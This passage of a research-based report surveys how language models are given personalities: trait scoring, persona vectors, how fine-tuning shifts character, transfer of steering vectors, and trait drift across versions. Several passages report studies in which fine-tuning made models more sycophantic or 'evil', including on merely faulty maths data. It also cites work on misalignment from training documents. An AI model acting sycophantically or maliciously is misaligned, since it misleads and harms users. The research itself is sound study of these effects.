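Herzig and colleagues' network depended on IBM's Personality Insights for personality trait scores, and the service no longer exists. According to IBM's software documentation, *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, customers could not set up the service after 1 December 2020, and IBM would delete any remaining installation a year later. The company offered no direct replacement. In November 2020, Sean Sodha wrote in *Watson PI Deprecated*, a thread on IBM's forum, that the service had been frozen for several years.

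Nobody can therefore relabel the original agents or score new ones on the scale that the network learned. Any surviving trained copy of the network will still accept scores that a developer enters by hand. A model trained on another program's labels might work well, but its scores would mean something different. Calefato and Lanubile found, for example, that IBM's scores barely correlated with those from Mairesse's recogniser.

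Herzig and colleagues' model is hard to reproduce exactly for two more reasons. Xing and Fernández noted in 2018 that Herzig's code was not readily available, and they adapted their own version of Li's program instead. IBM's service returned 52 scores, covering needs and values as well as the Big Five, and Herzig and colleagues don't state how many the network received. Xing and Fernández chose Mairesse's recogniser partly because it is open source, which makes their labels easier to recreate.

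### How fine-tuning shifts a model's character

Fine-tuning a network on data without a given speaker leaves that speaker's vector unchanged but changes the weights that act on it, so the speaker may sound different afterwards. The same applies to a soft prompt or a trait mapping. No direct test seems to exist for any of the three.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a persona set by a text prompt. After Occhipinti and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film dialogue, it copied fewer facts from the biographies in its prompt, and its characters became harder to recognise.

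Fine-tuning can also change a model's default character unintentionally. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Persona Vectors*, which introduced the extraction method that Feng and colleagues later applied to the Big Five. They focused mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to invent facts). They fine-tuned the chat models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that either displayed one of these traits openly or contained only mistakes in a narrow field, such as wrong medical advice or faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds of data shifted the models' traits, and faulty mathematics could make a model more evil even though the solutions contained nothing malicious.

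To measure the shift, Chen and colleagues recorded the model's average activation $\bar h$ on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then calculated how far it had moved in the direction of the trait's vector $v$:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Across the datasets, this activation measure correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed the trait. Researchers can therefore detect a change of character from the activations, without collecting and judging the model's replies.

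A similar calculation gives a warning before training starts. The original model answers each of the $n$ training prompts, and a program compares its answer $\hat y_i$ with the reply $y_i$ in the dataset:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(y_i) - h(\hat y_i)\right] \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the dataset's replies lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. The model's own replies are the baseline because training on replies already typical of the model changes it little. The comparison also works for single examples, so developers can remove the worst ones. In tests on real chat data, this comparison found harmful examples that an AI judge reading the text missed.

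Chen and colleagues tried two ways to counter a shift. One subtracts the vector from the activations whenever the fine-tuned model writes. This weakens the trait, but strong subtraction also lowers the model's score on general knowledge questions. The other adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to make the example replies more probable, so if the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, training shifts the weights less towards sycophancy. After the vector is removed, the model is closer to its original character, and it keeps more of its general ability than with subtraction.

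These tests covered undesirable traits, not assigned personalities. Feng and colleagues' Big Five vectors could in principle show whether fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, has made a cheerful character less outgoing, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Repeated fine-tuning does not always strengthen a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained models on synthetic data over several cycles and found that traits mostly persisted or faded under supervised fine-tuning. Repeated preference training with DPO could amplify them, but not if each cycle started again from the original model. These findings are a rough guide, because the experiment used only 12 questions per trait and the results depended on how the researchers generated the data.

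### Deliberate character training

Fine-tuning for personality can fail to set all of a model's traits together. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned five models on student essays labeled with whether the writer was high or low on each Big Five trait. They then had each model answer a questionnaire for all 32 combinations of labels and checked whether all five traits came out right. Guessing would get one combination right on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. No fine-tuned model got more than two right. The best score, three out of 32, came from a Gemma model before any fine-tuning.

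Training reduced the variation in answers across three wordings of the questionnaire by roughly 15 to 33 per cent. A model can become more consistent without getting closer to the requested personality. Student essays may also be a poor source for this training, because the students were not writing about situations that bring out every trait.

Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Persona Vectors*, which Lindsey co-wrote, narrow training data changed character broadly. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and data, but together they make it hard to predict how far a change will spread.

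Later training can also undo earlier training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI before its final training stages. The documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. The experiment measured alignment rather than personality, but it suggests that developers who train a character into a model should test the character again after any further training.

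### Activation vectors in related models

Activation vectors have the best evidence of surviving further training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits from 17 of these copies and used them to steer the finished chat model.

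The older copies couldn't follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had them continue descriptions of a character, such as one called Alex who intends to cause harm. They also scaled each vector to fit the model it was steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

$\mu$ is the typical length of the activations in that model, and $c$ sets the strength as a fraction of $\mu$. Activations grow or shrink considerably during training, so without this scaling the same vector could be too weak in one copy and too strong in another.

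Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and even these could steer the finished chat model, though vectors from later copies of the model generally had a stronger effect. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. A vector can therefore work in a later model whose own vector points in a rather different direction.

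Training on example conversations made impoliteness harder to bring out with a vector, and later preference training did the same for evil and sycophancy. A developer who reuses a vector after such training may need a larger coefficient to get the same result. Results on a second model, Apertus 8B, were mostly similar, but evil vectors from its earlier checkpoints had almost no effect on the finished chat model. None of the four traits tested is one of the Big Five, and an AI judge scored the replies.

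These vectors transfer because each stage of training starts from the previous stage's weights and inherits much of its internal representations. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) relies on this inheritance to transfer a vector in the opposite direction, taking it from a fine-tuned, misaligned version of Qwen 2.5 14B and adding it to the original model.

The loss in such transfers is clearer for mathematical reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve this skill and exchanged them between related models. On a scale where 0 is the model without vectors and 1 is the model with its own, pretrained models scored between 0.28 and 0.74 with vectors from versions tuned for instructions or mathematics. Most transfers helped, but a model's own vectors worked much better.

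### Moving to a different base model

An unrelated model has its own internal coding, and often activations of a different size, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can't be added to activations with 3,584. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes translating the vector. For a small and a large model from the same family, it learns a mapping between their activations and applies it to the small model's steering vector:

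$$\tilde v_{\text{large}} = A\, v_{\text{small}} + p$$

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) also translates vectors before using them in a model with a different architecture. Extracting a new personality vector is probably simpler than translating an old one, because Feng and colleagues' method needs only a small set of instructions and questions, which work for any chat model.

Soft prompts and adapters have to be trained again for a new base model. In FATE-5, for example, a network turns trait scores into a soft prompt, and Cho and colleagues trained it separately for each of three language models. A developer can still reuse the training data, such as BIG5-CHAT's labelled replies or a collection of one person's messages.

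A text prompt is the easiest to move to a new model, but its effect varies between models. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested seven models with the same ADHD characters and found that the models differed in how strongly they showed the symptoms and how fast the symptoms faded.

### Trait changes between versions

Developers who stay with one company's models can still see changes in personality and style between versions. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gave 500 prompts from real users to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini released over about a year. An AI judge compared each reply with GPT-4o's on traits such as politeness, enthusiasm and use of bold text. The paper calls these personality traits, though most of them are closer to style. Formatting differed widely between versions, while some other traits, such as how often a model raises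 ethical considerations, differed little. ChatGPT changed more over time than Claude or Gemini.

Two versions of a model can share a name and still differ greatly. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the Arena version's reply as showing more of the trait, minus the share in which it picked the public version's.

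| Trait | Score |
|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.97 |
| Uses bold and italics | 0.96 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Uses personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Formal | −0.37 |
| Concise | −0.75 |

A prompt that asks for a slightly enthusiastic character would probably produce very different results in these two models, because one is already effusive.

Questionnaire scores also seem to drift over a longer period. In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, conscientiousness rose by 0.077 a year and agreeableness by 0.058, while neuroticism fell by 0.055. Extraversion showed no clear trend. They suggest that models increasingly learn from text and feedback that reward pleasant answers.

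Some of the rise may come from models learning to answer the questions at all. In the fitted lines, all five traits start between 0.49 and 0.56, near the middle of the scale, and early models that chose an option by its position would also score near the middle. The scores also come from different tests and prompts.

If the drift is real, a prompt for an anxious or careless character has to overcome a stronger default with each model generation. There seems to be no published test in which human readers judge whether the same Big Five prompt still produces the same-sounding character in successive versions of one model.
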